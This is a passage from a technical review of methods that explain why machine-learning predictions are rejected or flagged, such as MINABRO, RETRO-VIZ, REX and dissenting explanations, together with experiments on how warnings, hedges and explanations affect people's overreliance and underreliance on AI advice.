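s_max(E) ≤ t₊ and s_min(E) ≥ t₋

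Here t₊ and t₋ are the limits of the rejection zone (1 and −1 in the loan example). To compute s_max(E), the method keeps the features in E at their actual values and sets every other feature to whichever end of its range gives the highest score. It computes s_min(E) the same way, but uses the end that gives the lowest score.

Suppose monthly income can range from $1,000 to $6,000, extra cards from 0 to 2 and years in the job from 0 to 8.

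| Values held fixed | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score | Rejection guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | 1.3 | No |
| Cards and years | −1.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Income and cards | 0.0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Income and years | −0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |

No single value is enough to guarantee the rejection, so the smallest explanation has two features. If the method returns income and cards, the loan officer knows that correcting the applicant's years in the job could not lead to a prediction. But a second explanation is equally small, and an officer who sees only the first might wrongly conclude that the number of cards is essential to the rejection.

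For an accepted prediction, the score has to stay on one side of a single limit, so the method can add features in order of their effect until the guarantee holds. For a rejected prediction, the score has to stay between two limits, and the feature that helps most with one may help little with the other. Fernandes and Rocha therefore use integer programming, which searches over yes-or-no choices for each feature. This search could take very long in theory but was fast in practice. The table compares averages for rejected cases between MINABRO and AbLinRO, an earlier method that leaves out redundant features but does not always find the smallest set.

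| Data set | Features available | MINABRO: features used | MINABRO: time | AbLinRO: features used | AbLinRO: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 2.6 | 1.5 ms | 2.7 | 0.24 s |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 8 | 8.0 | 1.9 ms | 8.0 | 0.33 s |
| Heart disease | 13 | 6.8 | 2.0 ms | 6.6 | 0.97 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 2.0 | 1.8 ms | 2.0 | 1.4 s |
| Spam email | 57 | 44.0 | 5.5 ms | 48.9 | 3.8 s |
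| Handwritten digits (3 or 8) | 784 | 533 | 167 ms | 573 | 65 s |

The heart disease figures are inconsistent because the smallest valid explanations cannot be larger on average than other valid explanations of the same cases. One of the programs may have made an error, or they may have applied slightly different limits.

Even the smallest explanation can be too long to help a person check it, such as a list of 533 pixels. Explanations are long partly because the guarantee covers every combination of the remaining values, including impossible ones, such as an 18-year-old with 30 years in a job. Anchors, a method that accepts rules that hold only most of the time, gave much shorter explanations, but its explanations for the rejected digits contained no pixels.

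The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the rejection was sensible. In the diabetes data, the model rejected 3 of 231 cases, and the accuracy figures imply that its answer would have been right for one of them. The explanations for all three rejections listed all eight features.

### Borderline cases and unfamiliar ones

The 2022 counterfactual study used classifiers that represent each class by a few typical cases, called prototypes, and give a new case the label of the nearest one. One of its rejection rules, relative similarity, scores the certainty of a prediction as

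r = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

where d₁ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class. Suppose the two prototypes lie at 0 and 10 on a line. A case at 4.9, almost halfway between them, scores 0.04. A case at −1,000 scores 0.01, because at that distance the gap between the prototypes hardly matters. The rule would reject both for very different reasons.

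In *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification*, Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues (2024) draw a double cone between the two prototypes, with a prototype at each tip. They call a rejected case borderline if it lies inside the double cone and an outlier otherwise. In medicine, a borderline result may mean that the patient is between healthy and ill. An outlier may mean that the patient has a condition the model does not cover, or that a measurement was faulty and the test should be repeated. The two components of Shahbazi and Asudeh's distrust score make a similar distinction.

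The researchers tested the labels on steroid measurements from 147 patients with adrenal tumors. When they blended accepted cases from the two classes, 76–82% of the blends became borderline cases and almost none became outliers. When they added strong noise to five measurements, 61% of the cases became outliers and 7% became borderline, but with weaker noise, borderline cases outnumbered outliers. Blends fall between the classes by construction, so the blending result mainly confirms that the definition works as intended. It does not show that the labels are right for patients whom the model rejects in practice.

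Some methods cover only one of these causes. *L2loRe*, by Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, rejects a prediction if a small change to the case would change the prediction. That small change also serves as the explanation, so the same calculation produces both the rejection and the reason for it. On criminal records from the COMPAS data, rejecting about 60% of cases raised accuracy from 72% to 83%. But this method would accept the prediction for the case at −1,000, since only a huge change would alter its label.

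### Explaining expected error

A rejection is not the only kind of warning that needs a reason. RETRO-VIZ, which de Bie, Lucic and Haned (2021), in *To Trust or Not to Trust a Regressor*, developed for a large retailer, scores predictions of numbers such as store sales and displays the evidence behind the score. It first discards the 10% of training cases on which the model made its largest errors. It then finds the new case's nearest neighbors among the rest and computes

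R = −(β d₁ + (1 − β) d₂)

Here d₁ is the average distance to the neighbors, and d₂ is the gap between the prediction and the neighbors' average outcome. The default β of 0.5 gives them equal weight, which makes sense only if the features and outcomes are on comparable scales. An optional step converts R to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

The plot has a vertical axis for every feature and one for the outcome. A red line shows the new case and blue lines show its neighbors. In one example, a store with a score of 0.091 has much more floor space and advertising than its neighbors but a similar sales forecast. An analyst could infer that the forecast is doubtful and probably too low.

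The score fell as the error rose in all 117 combinations of data set and model, with an average correlation of −0.56. Many of these tests favored a distance-based score, because the researchers created errors by pushing important features far outside their usual range. The correlations were generally weaker for models based on decision trees, whose predictions stay within the range of the training outcomes, which makes d₂ less informative.

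De Bie and colleagues also tested the plots on 41 data scientists and analysts at the company. When shown pairs of plots without scores, 93–98% picked the prediction that RETRO rated as more trustworthy. When asked to explain in words why a prediction was or wasn't trustworthy, 68–83% gave the expected reason. These results show that people can read the plots, but their answers were checked against the RETRO score, not the predictions' actual errors. The researchers stress that a trustworthy prediction in their sense can still be wrong, yet 63% of participants agreed that the plot showed how accurate the prediction was.

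*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that if the model had too little similar training data, the system should replace the usual list of important features with the explanation "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training." If there is enough data, the system shows a counterfactual when the classes overlap and the important features when they are well separated.

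Withholding the list is sensible, but the replacement sentence presents a lack of data as the reason the model made the prediction, when it is a reason to doubt the prediction. "The training data contain few cases like this one" would be more accurate.

The main evidence for the proposal comes from ten small data sets. Counterfactuals were closer to the original case where classes overlapped more, with correlations of −0.45 to −0.89 for the best of three uncertainty measures. This follows partly from how the researchers defined a counterfactual, as the nearest training case with a different label, because such cases are close wherever classes overlap. The case for withholding explanations rests largely on two examples, one from a glass data set and one from digit images, in which the most unfamiliar input received an explanation that made little sense. Zhu and colleagues did not test the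 replacement sentence on users.

### When a poor explanation triggers the rejection

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) goes further by proposing a system, REX, that withholds the prediction itself if its explanation is poor. REX trains a second classifier on explanations labeled good or bad. This classifier's inputs are the weight the explanation gives to each feature, how faithfully the explanation reflects the model, and how much the explanation varies when recomputed.

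For a test with people, the researchers used a model that estimates the chance that a soccer shot becomes a goal. They recruited 175 people who knew the sport and collected five ratings for each of 1,050 explanations. Each participant saw the players' positions, the predicted chance and arrows showing how features such as the distance to the goal affected it. The table gives the chance that each score ranks a good explanation above a bad one.

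| Score used for rejection | AUROC |
|---|---|
| REX | 0.64 |
| An existing model of human ratings | 0.53 |
| Novelty of the explanation | 0.49 |
| The model's confidence | 0.46 |
| Novelty of the shot | 0.39 |

Ordinary warning scores were no better than chance at finding explanations that people disliked. REX did better but was still far from reliable, even after the researchers removed explanations on which the raters disagreed.

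The REX paper does not test whether predictions with poor explanations are more often wrong, and it states that REX does not aim to improve accuracy. A REX rejection is therefore a warning about the explanation, and the prediction may still be correct. The filter could make the remaining errors harder to spot, because users would see mostly plausible explanations, like the fretboard that supported the wrong label for a guitar. It could also hide useful clues, since users who never saw the snow in the wolf explanations would be less likely to notice that the classifier was poor.

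### What makes a reason for doubt good

A good reason for rejecting a prediction should be faithful to the rejection rule, point to a real cause of error and help the user decide what to do. A reason can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, if a bank's rule rejects the model's prediction for every applicant whose surname begins with Q, the reason "the surname begins with Q" is faithful to the rule and easy to check, but it has nothing to do with errors.

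Faithful reasons can also differ between equally good models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared explanations from models that made identical predictions on 24 data sets. In 35.4% of comparisons, the models ranked the features in substantially different orders. In one example, two models rate a defendant as high risk, one mainly because of prior convictions and the other mainly because of age. The study covered explanations of predictions, but explanations of rejections also depend on the model, so they could differ in the same way.

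| Method | Faithful to the rule | Points to a real cause | Helps the user act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals (Artelt and colleagues) | Built into the method | Tested with added noise | Not tested |
| "Even if" (Artelt and Hammer) | Tested | Tested with added noise | Not tested |
| Local tree (Artelt and colleagues) | Tested | Tested with added noise | Not tested |
| MINABRO (Fernandes and Rocha) | Proved | Not tested | Not tested |
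| Borderline or outlier (Brinkrolf and colleagues) | Built into the method | Tested with altered cases | Not tested |
| L2loRe (Punzi and colleagues) | Built into the method | Not tested | Not tested |
| RETRO-VIZ (de Bie and colleagues) | Built into the method | Tested for the score, not the reason | Tested for understanding, not decisions |
| Lack of data (Zhu and colleagues) | Built into the method | Two examples | Not tested |
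| REX (Stradiotti and colleagues) | Gives no reason for its rejections | Not tested | Ratings of explanations, not decisions |

The tests with added noise are weaker evidence than they may seem. The noise caused the rejection, but the model might still have given the right answer. A fairer test would check whether the explanation identifies the known cause of a wrong prediction, such as a misplaced decimal point in an income.

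A faithful explanation can also make a bad warning more persuasive. Suppose 30 of 100 flagged predictions are wrong and 70 are correct, and users set aside half of each group. If adding an explanation raises this to 80% in both groups, users will set aside 9 more wrong predictions but also 21 more correct ones. An explanation improves on the flag alone only if it persuades users more often when the prediction is wrong than when it is correct, and none of these studies measured that.

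## What explanations and warnings do to human decisions

To test whether an explanation or a warning improves decisions, researchers need to measure the rates of both overreliance, which is following the model's output when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. A warning that made people ignore the model entirely would eliminate overreliance, so a fall in that rate alone doesn't show that decisions improved. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported overreliance but only 8 reported underreliance, although some of the others used related measures.

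### Explanations and agreement

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, criticize many earlier experiments for pairing people with an AI far more accurate than they were. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made these people follow the AI more often, even a bad explanation, would have raised their accuracy.

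Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: classifying 50 beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying 50 book reviews the same way, and answering 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In pilot tests, people alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews, 85% of the book reviews and 67% of the logic questions.

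Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, chosen by either LIME or one of the researchers. For logic questions, it was a short written argument. One version explained only the AI's answer, and another also argued for its second choice. A later section covers a related idea, arguments against a model's answer.

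People judging beer reviews were right 82% of the time on their own and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. The AI alone was right 84% of the time. When people also saw an explanation of the answer, they scored 88%, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often in both cases. These effects can cancel out. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews and wrong on 8. If, to use invented percentages, an explanation raised people's accuracy from 95% to 97% on the 42 and lowered it from 55% to 45% on the 8, they would get about 44.3 reviews right with or without it.

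Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found it easy to judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, so they may have noticed its mistakes and learned to ignore it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that gave reasons for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was below its median. The low-confidence half of each set of reviews contained seven of the AI's eight errors. People agreed with the AI less often in that half, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. One difficulty is that 18 of the 25 answers in that half were correct, so people also had many chances to reject a good answer. On the logic questions, someone who rightly rejected the AI's answer still had to choose among three others.

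Participants' opinions of the AI's help did not reliably reflect its effect on their accuracy. On beer reviews, 70% rated the help as useful when it came with adaptive explanations by a person, compared with 57% when they saw only the AI's confidence, but their accuracy was not significantly better with the explanations.

### Following the AI on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalyzed the logic questions and found that trusting the AI too much was only a small part of these people's problem. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from the person's own, so someone can follow the AI in the right proportion of cases but still follow it in the wrong cases.

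Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. The AI is confident about 50 of them and right on 45 of those. It is unsure about the other 50 and right on only 15 of those. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions under several strategies.

| Strategy | AI answers followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 100 | 60 |
| Follow the AI only when it is confident | 50 | 80 |
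| Follow all its confident answers and 10 others | 60 | 76 |
| Follow 30 answers from each group | 60 | 52 |
| Follow 25 answers from each group | 50 | 50 |

Guo and colleagues compare a person's score, B, with three others. R is the best score that anyone could expect with the available information, here 80. R₀ is the better of always following the AI and never following it, here 60. Rᵐ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as this person does. They then divide the person's losses by Δ = R − R₀, the most that combining the two sources could gain:

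reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/Δ

For the person who follows 30 answers from each group, Rᵐ is 76 and B is 52. The reliance loss is therefore 4/20 = 0.2, and the discrimination loss is 24/20 = 1.2. Persuading this person to follow only 25 from each group would bring reliance to the ideal level but reduce correct decisions to 50.

In the LSAT data, people followed the AI somewhat too often, but the resulting reliance loss was very small. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, which came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. No type of explanation significantly reduced either loss. But the size of the discrimination loss depends on a demanding standard. The main estimate of R treats the experiment's own results as known in advance, which almost gives the ideal decision-maker an answer key. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with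 a more cautious estimate, so the pattern does not depend entirely on that choice.

### When an explanation makes checking cheap

LIME's developers had reported more encouraging results, but their main test of trust in individual predictions used simulated users. In models that classified book and DVD reviews, they randomly marked a quarter of the features as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user distrusted a prediction if removing the untrustworthy features named in the explanation changed the answer of LIME's simple linear model. LIME identified trustworthy predictions better than the three other methods tested, for every classifier they tried.

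The simulated user knew which features to distrust and recalculated the answer every time, whereas a real reader has to decide which words are bad reasons and estimate how much those words affected the prediction. In the LIME paper's tests with real people, participants who saw explanations usually picked the better of two classifiers, but they were judging whole models rather than single predictions.

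People may not change their decisions even when a model's explanation is absurd. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) recruited 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs and showed most of them a model's guess. Some also saw a heat map that supposedly marked the parts of the photograph behind the model's guess. For one group, the program placed the marks at random near the edge of the picture, away from the face. This group's guesses did not move significantly further from the model's, although the data don't rule out a shift of up to about 1.5 years. They rated the explanations 4.71 out of 7 for being clear and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for genuine heat maps.

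Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people neglect explanations when checking them takes too much effort. Reading an argument about a logic question may take as long as answering the question. They therefore chose mazes, where checking an answer could take much less effort than finding one.

Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to find the real one with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Five studies with 731 people varied the effort and the reward:

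- **Size of the maze:** Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares but not in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25, where people could more easily find the exit themselves.
- **Form of the explanation:** Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than highlighted paths, and were no better than no explanation.
- **Visibility of the error:** When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody followed a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
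- **Payment:** People followed fewer wrong answers when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them 1 cent.
- **Value of the explanation:** People attached a higher monetary value to explanations that were easier to understand, and to explanations of harder mazes.

This account fits the results on logic questions, where explanations did little to make checking easier. It also suggests a rough way to calculate when people will check. If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, a check that catches every error is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents. A person will make the check if they value the time and effort it takes at less than 10 cents. A warning that raised the estimated chance of an error from 20% to 60% would make the same check worth 30 cents. Explanations can therefore help by making checks easier, and warnings can help by showing which checks are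 likely to be worth the effort.

The maze explanations made every error visible, which few real explanations do. Highlighted words in a review, for example, show nothing as plainly wrong as a path through a wall. The blue path is even less typical, since a program that can tell where the path crosses a wall could simply reject the answer.

In the largest mazes, highlighted paths also raised overall accuracy, so people were not just rejecting more answers, whether right or wrong. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and their main measure was overreliance alone.

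### Pointing out an unusual case

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a warning that included the reason to doubt a prediction. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple linear model. One version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so its predicted price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high.

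In the first experiment, some of the 1,250 participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the formula were less likely to correct its prices for the apartments with too many bathrooms. The researchers suspected that all the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartments' odd features.

A later experiment with 800 people tested this idea. Half the participants saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. For both unusual apartments in the test, their estimates were significantly further from the model's inflated prices than those of participants who saw no message. Seeing the model's exact formula had previously made people's estimates worse, but it made no significant difference among those who saw the message.

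The experiment did not measure underreliance on flagged cases. The message appeared only for two invented apartments, and the model overpriced both. A real detector of unusual inputs would also flag apartments that the model had priced well, and some users would then make good predictions worse. The message also helped readers see which way to adjust the price, which a distrust score of 0.888 does not do. Most people can guess that a third bathroom does not add $350,000 to a tiny apartment, so they knew to lower the price.

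Another way to give a reason is to show how much similar cases vary. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a test in which 11 physicians and 3 final-year medical students used a model that sorts heartbeats into one normal and three abnormal types. For each new heartbeat, the display took the 50 training examples that the model treated as most similar, showed how many belonged to each type, and overlaid their traces. One clean line meant the examples were consistent, while a tangle suggested that the model's answer had weak support. Shahbazi and Asudeh's uncertainty probability also measures disagreement among neighboring examples, but this display let clinicians see how those examples differed.

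For comparison, the clinicians also used a display with LIME highlights and the model's probability. In a third version, they could edit the heartbeat and see whether the answer changed.

| Display | Agreed with correct predictions | Agreed with wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Similar heartbeats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar heartbeats and editing | 67% | 50% |

When shown LIME highlights, the clinicians agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. Some abandoned their first impression and looked for features that would justify the model's mistake. When shown similar heartbeats, they agreed less often with wrong predictions and slightly more often with correct ones. They often asked for more information about the patient instead of rejecting a wrong prediction outright, which is a sensible response to an undercutting defeater.

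The evidence is thin, because each clinician saw only four wrong predictions with each display and the results varied widely between clinicians. Every display also included an explanation, so the similar heartbeats may have helped, the highlights may have done harm, or both. The clinicians were thinking aloud for researchers, which probably made them more careful than they would be on a busy ward.

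### Disclaimers, highlighted words and implied answers

For language models, the simplest warning is a general reminder that the answer may be wrong. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared such a disclaimer with two other interventions in a randomized experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was bad.

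One group saw the advice unchanged. For a second group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw words in pink or red if the model had given them a low probability. A fourth group saw the reasoning without the conclusion and had to work out the implied answer.

The table compares each intervention with plain advice. On the jar task, people could move partway towards the advice, so the results depend on how large a move counts as relying on the model.

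| Intervention | LSAT: overreliance | LSAT: underreliance | Jars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Lower | Lower | No clear improvement |
| Highlighted words | Lower | Higher, but not significantly | Fewer people fully adopted good advice |
| Implied answer | Lower | Higher, but not significantly | Less overreliance, but more underreliance by the loosest definition |

Only the disclaimer on the LSAT questions significantly improved the researchers' combined measure of reliance. This is surprising because the same sentence followed every answer, so it couldn't show which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to check the reasoning, which can expose errors. Guo and colleagues found something similar in data from the fake-review task, where a statement of the AI's overall accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than heat maps did.

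However, everyone in the experiment answered the same two LSAT questions, so the result may depend on those questions. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Overall, people were right 36.0% of the time before the advice and 46.1% after it. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have reached 62.1%.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on wrong answers from AI advisers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, medical students who saw the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as readily as those who did not. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In an experiment with three tasks, they helped people find errors and rely on the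 system more appropriately.

### Hedged answers

A model can also express doubt within its answer, and people respond strongly to the wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people chose to rely on an answer that began with a given phrase.

| Opening words | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
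| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between the first and last rows is very large.

Whether a hedge helps depends on when the model uses it. Suppose people rely on 4% of hedged answers and 84% of confident ones. If the model hedges half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its correct ones, people will rely on 44% of the wrong answers and 76% of the correct ones. If it instead hedges half of all its answers at random, they will rely on 44% of both. Overreliance is the same in both cases, but random hedging leads people to reject many more correct answers.

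Kim and colleagues tested openings such as "I'm not sure, but..." in an AI search engine's answers to medical questions. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites that experiment as evidence that hedging reduces overreliance. The effect of hedging on underreliance would depend on how often the model also hedged correct answers. Hedging also cannot help with errors that the model makes with high confidence.

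### Sources and evidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared the effects of explanations, sources and inconsistencies in a model's answers. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, much as in the earlier experiment on reviews and logic questions. People who saw explanations also thought the answers were better and asked fewer follow-up questions. Sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers.

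People may respond more to the presence of a source than to its content. Warren and colleagues note that participants in that experiment clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. A list of respectable links that nobody opens might therefore reassure people about a false answer.

In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers on eight claims with help from a language model, Qwen2.5-14B. For each claim, participants saw the model's verdict and its certainty, and could open two documents on the same screen. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, for example that the two documents conflicted.

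Participants in every group named the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the model was correct or certain. Those who saw an explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. The more people trusted the system, the more they tended to depend on its explanations rather than on the evidence.

These findings fit the idea that people check when checking takes little effort. They also reveal a risk that the people most inclined to believe the model will rely on an explanation instead of the evidence. However, calling a document useful doesn't mean using it to reach a better decision, and the researchers had selected relevant documents in advance.

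### Telling better judgment from lower trust

If a warning makes people follow fewer wrong answers and also fewer correct ones, they may have become better at telling the two apart, or they may just have become more cautious. Researchers have to look at both rates together to distinguish these effects.

Bo and colleagues measure reliance using only the cases where a person's first answer differs from the model's. They divide the share of good advice people follow by the share of bad advice they follow. A ratio of 1 means people cannot tell good advice from bad, and higher values are supposed to mean more appropriate reliance.

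But this ratio can also rise when people only become more cautious. The table uses a hypothetical person who finds correct answers, on average, one standard deviation more convincing than wrong ones, and who follows every answer that is convincing enough to pass a threshold. The threshold rises by one standard deviation, while the person's ability to judge answers stays the same.

| | Correct answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Ratio | d′ |
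|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 84% | 50% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Higher threshold | 50% | 16% | 3.1 | 1.0 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to say yes. It converts each percentage into a distance on the normal curve and subtracts one from the other:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(share of correct answers followed) − Φ⁻¹(share of wrong answers followed)

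Here d′ stays at 1.0, correctly showing that judgment has not improved. The calculation assumes that both kinds of answer vary in the same bell-shaped way, which may not be true of real advice.

The evidence for a warning or explanation is most convincing when people follow fewer wrong answers without following fewer correct ones, since greater caution alone would reduce both. The LSAT disclaimer had this effect on two questions, and the display of similar heartbeats had it with 14 clinicians. Highlighted words and implied answers did not, so they may mostly have made people trust the model less.

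If a warning makes people follow fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, its value depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose it lowers the share of wrong answers that people follow by 20 percentage points and the share of correct ones by 10. Suppose also that people who reject a wrong answer find the right one, while those who reject a correct answer get it wrong. If half of 100 answers are wrong, as in Bo and colleagues' LSAT task, the warning prevents 10 mistakes and causes 5. If only 5 are wrong, it prevents 1 mistake and causes 9.5. Under these assumptions, the warning helps only when more than a third of the answers are wrong. Current language models make far fewer errors than that on many tasks, so a warning that helps in an experiment with frequent errors could make decisions worse in practice.

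In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Without this step, a researcher cannot tell whether a person followed a wrong answer or had already reached it alone. But answering first can change how people respond to the AI. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to price the apartments before seeing the model, those who saw its formula were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. Many products show the AI's answer immediately, so these experiments may underestimate overreliance in everyday use.

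Language models make overreliance harder to measure because an answer can be partly right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that people also use these models for personal advice and other questions without a clear correct answer. Suppose a user accepts a travel plan with nine good suggestions and one closed museum. It would be more informative to record which suggestions the user checked, and whether the museum was among them, than to apply a single label of "overreliance".

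### Frequent warnings

People may stop reacting to warnings after seeing many false ones, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Bo and colleagues expect it to make a fixed disclaimer less effective over time, and suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely. Their experiment could not test this, because it had four questions and half the participants finished in under ten minutes. The message about unusual apartments appeared only twice. Neither result shows how people would respond to the same warning after six months.

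Workplace records are also hard to interpret. For example, nurses who did not say they would notify a doctor about a COMPOSER alert had not necessarily ignored it, because some of those patients were already receiving treatment.

Ignoring warnings can also be a reasonable choice. In the maze calculation, a check was worth 10 cents when 20% of answers were wrong. If only 7% of flagged answers are wrong, as in an earlier example, a check is worth 3.5 cents. A person for whom the effort of checking costs 5 cents will skip the check even without fatigue.

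To test whether staff ignore warnings because of fatigue or because too many warnings are wrong, a hospital could tell them at the start what share of the warnings are right, keep that share constant, and compare how they respond to correct warnings in the first week and the twentieth. If they responded to fewer by the twentieth week, that would suggest fatigue, and fewer interruptions might help. If they ignored most warnings from the beginning, it would be better to improve the detector or raise its threshold.

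## Arguments against the model's answer

A score or a disclaimer gives people a reason to be careful, but no argument for a different answer. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) proposes supplying one. It compares the person who decides to a judge, who should hear both sides before ruling.

When two classifiers, f and g, give different labels to the same input, an explanation of g's label is called a dissenting explanation because it gives a reason against f's label. In the bail case, f might predict "high risk", with an explanation that lists three earlier arrests. g might predict "low risk", with an explanation that lists perfect attendance at four hearings. In Pollock's terms, g's explanation provides a rebutting defeater.

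### How often two accurate models can disagree

Two models can give different labels only if at least one of them is wrong. This puts a limit on how often they disagree:

disagreement rate ≤ error rate of f + error rate of g

Two models that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on at most 10% of cases, and they reach that limit only if they never err on the same case. Disagreement becomes rarer as models improve, and it doesn't occur in cases where both models make the same mistake.

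Reingold and colleagues worked with models that classify hotel reviews as real or fake. A linear model was right on 87% of test reviews and a neural network on 79%, so they could have disagreed on up to 34% (13% + 21%). They actually disagreed on about 10%, or 32 of 320 reviews. These figures cannot all be right. At those accuracies, the network made about 26 more errors than the linear model, so it could have been right in only about 3 of the 32 disagreements, but the researchers' experiment used 8 reviews that the network got right and the linear model got wrong.

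### Training a model to dissent

A second model trained in the ordinary way will produce some disagreements. To get more, Reingold and colleagues tried adding a penalty for agreement to the quantity that g minimizes in training:

loss = average of ℓ(g(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ × average of ℓ(g(xᵢ), opposite of f(xᵢ))

Here yᵢ is the true label, ℓ measures how far g's output is from a given label, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. They also tried keeping the loss unchanged and weighting each training case that f got wrong by 1 + λ instead of 1.

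The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of test reviews. The linear model, f, mislabeled 38 of the 320.

| Training method | λ | Accuracy of g | Disagreements | Disagreements in which g was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for agreement | 0 | 88.9% | 28 | 15 |
| Penalty for agreement | 0.5 | 80.7% | 53 | 14 |
| Extra weight on f's errors | 0 | 85.9% | 28 | 11 |
| Extra weight on f's errors | 50 | 82.6% | 48 | 15 |

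The penalty nearly doubled the number of disagreements but did not increase the number in which g was right. The extra weight did slightly better, raising the number of disagreements by 20 and the number in which g was right by 4.

Only about 28% of the test reviews drew a dissent from any of ten models trained to disagree. To produce a dissent for any chosen review, the researchers added that review to the training data with the opposite label and trained a new model. With 1,280 training reviews, this changed the label 54% of the time. With 320, it changed the label 91% of the time, and the new model's accuracy was 84%. With 80, it always changed the label, but accuracy fell to 68%.

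When an argument against a prediction is produced on request, its existence is not evidence that the prediction is wrong. The reader has to judge its content, as with a defense speech in court, which every defendant gets whether guilty or innocent.

### The hotel review experiment

Reingold and colleagues asked 178 people online to judge 20 reviews of Chicago hotels. Some came from real guests and others from people paid to invent them. Everyone saw the linear model's label for each review, and that label was wrong for 8 of the 20. The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups of about 45:

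- The first group saw only the label.
- The second also saw an explanation, in which LIME highlighted the words that supported the label.
- The third saw that explanation and then a dissenting one, with the neural network's opposite label and the words that supported it.
- The fourth saw words for and against the label, all from the linear model.

The researchers expected people to agree with wrong labels more often when shown a single explanation with the label than when shown the label alone. The results did not support this, although Bansal and colleagues had found such an effect on other tasks.

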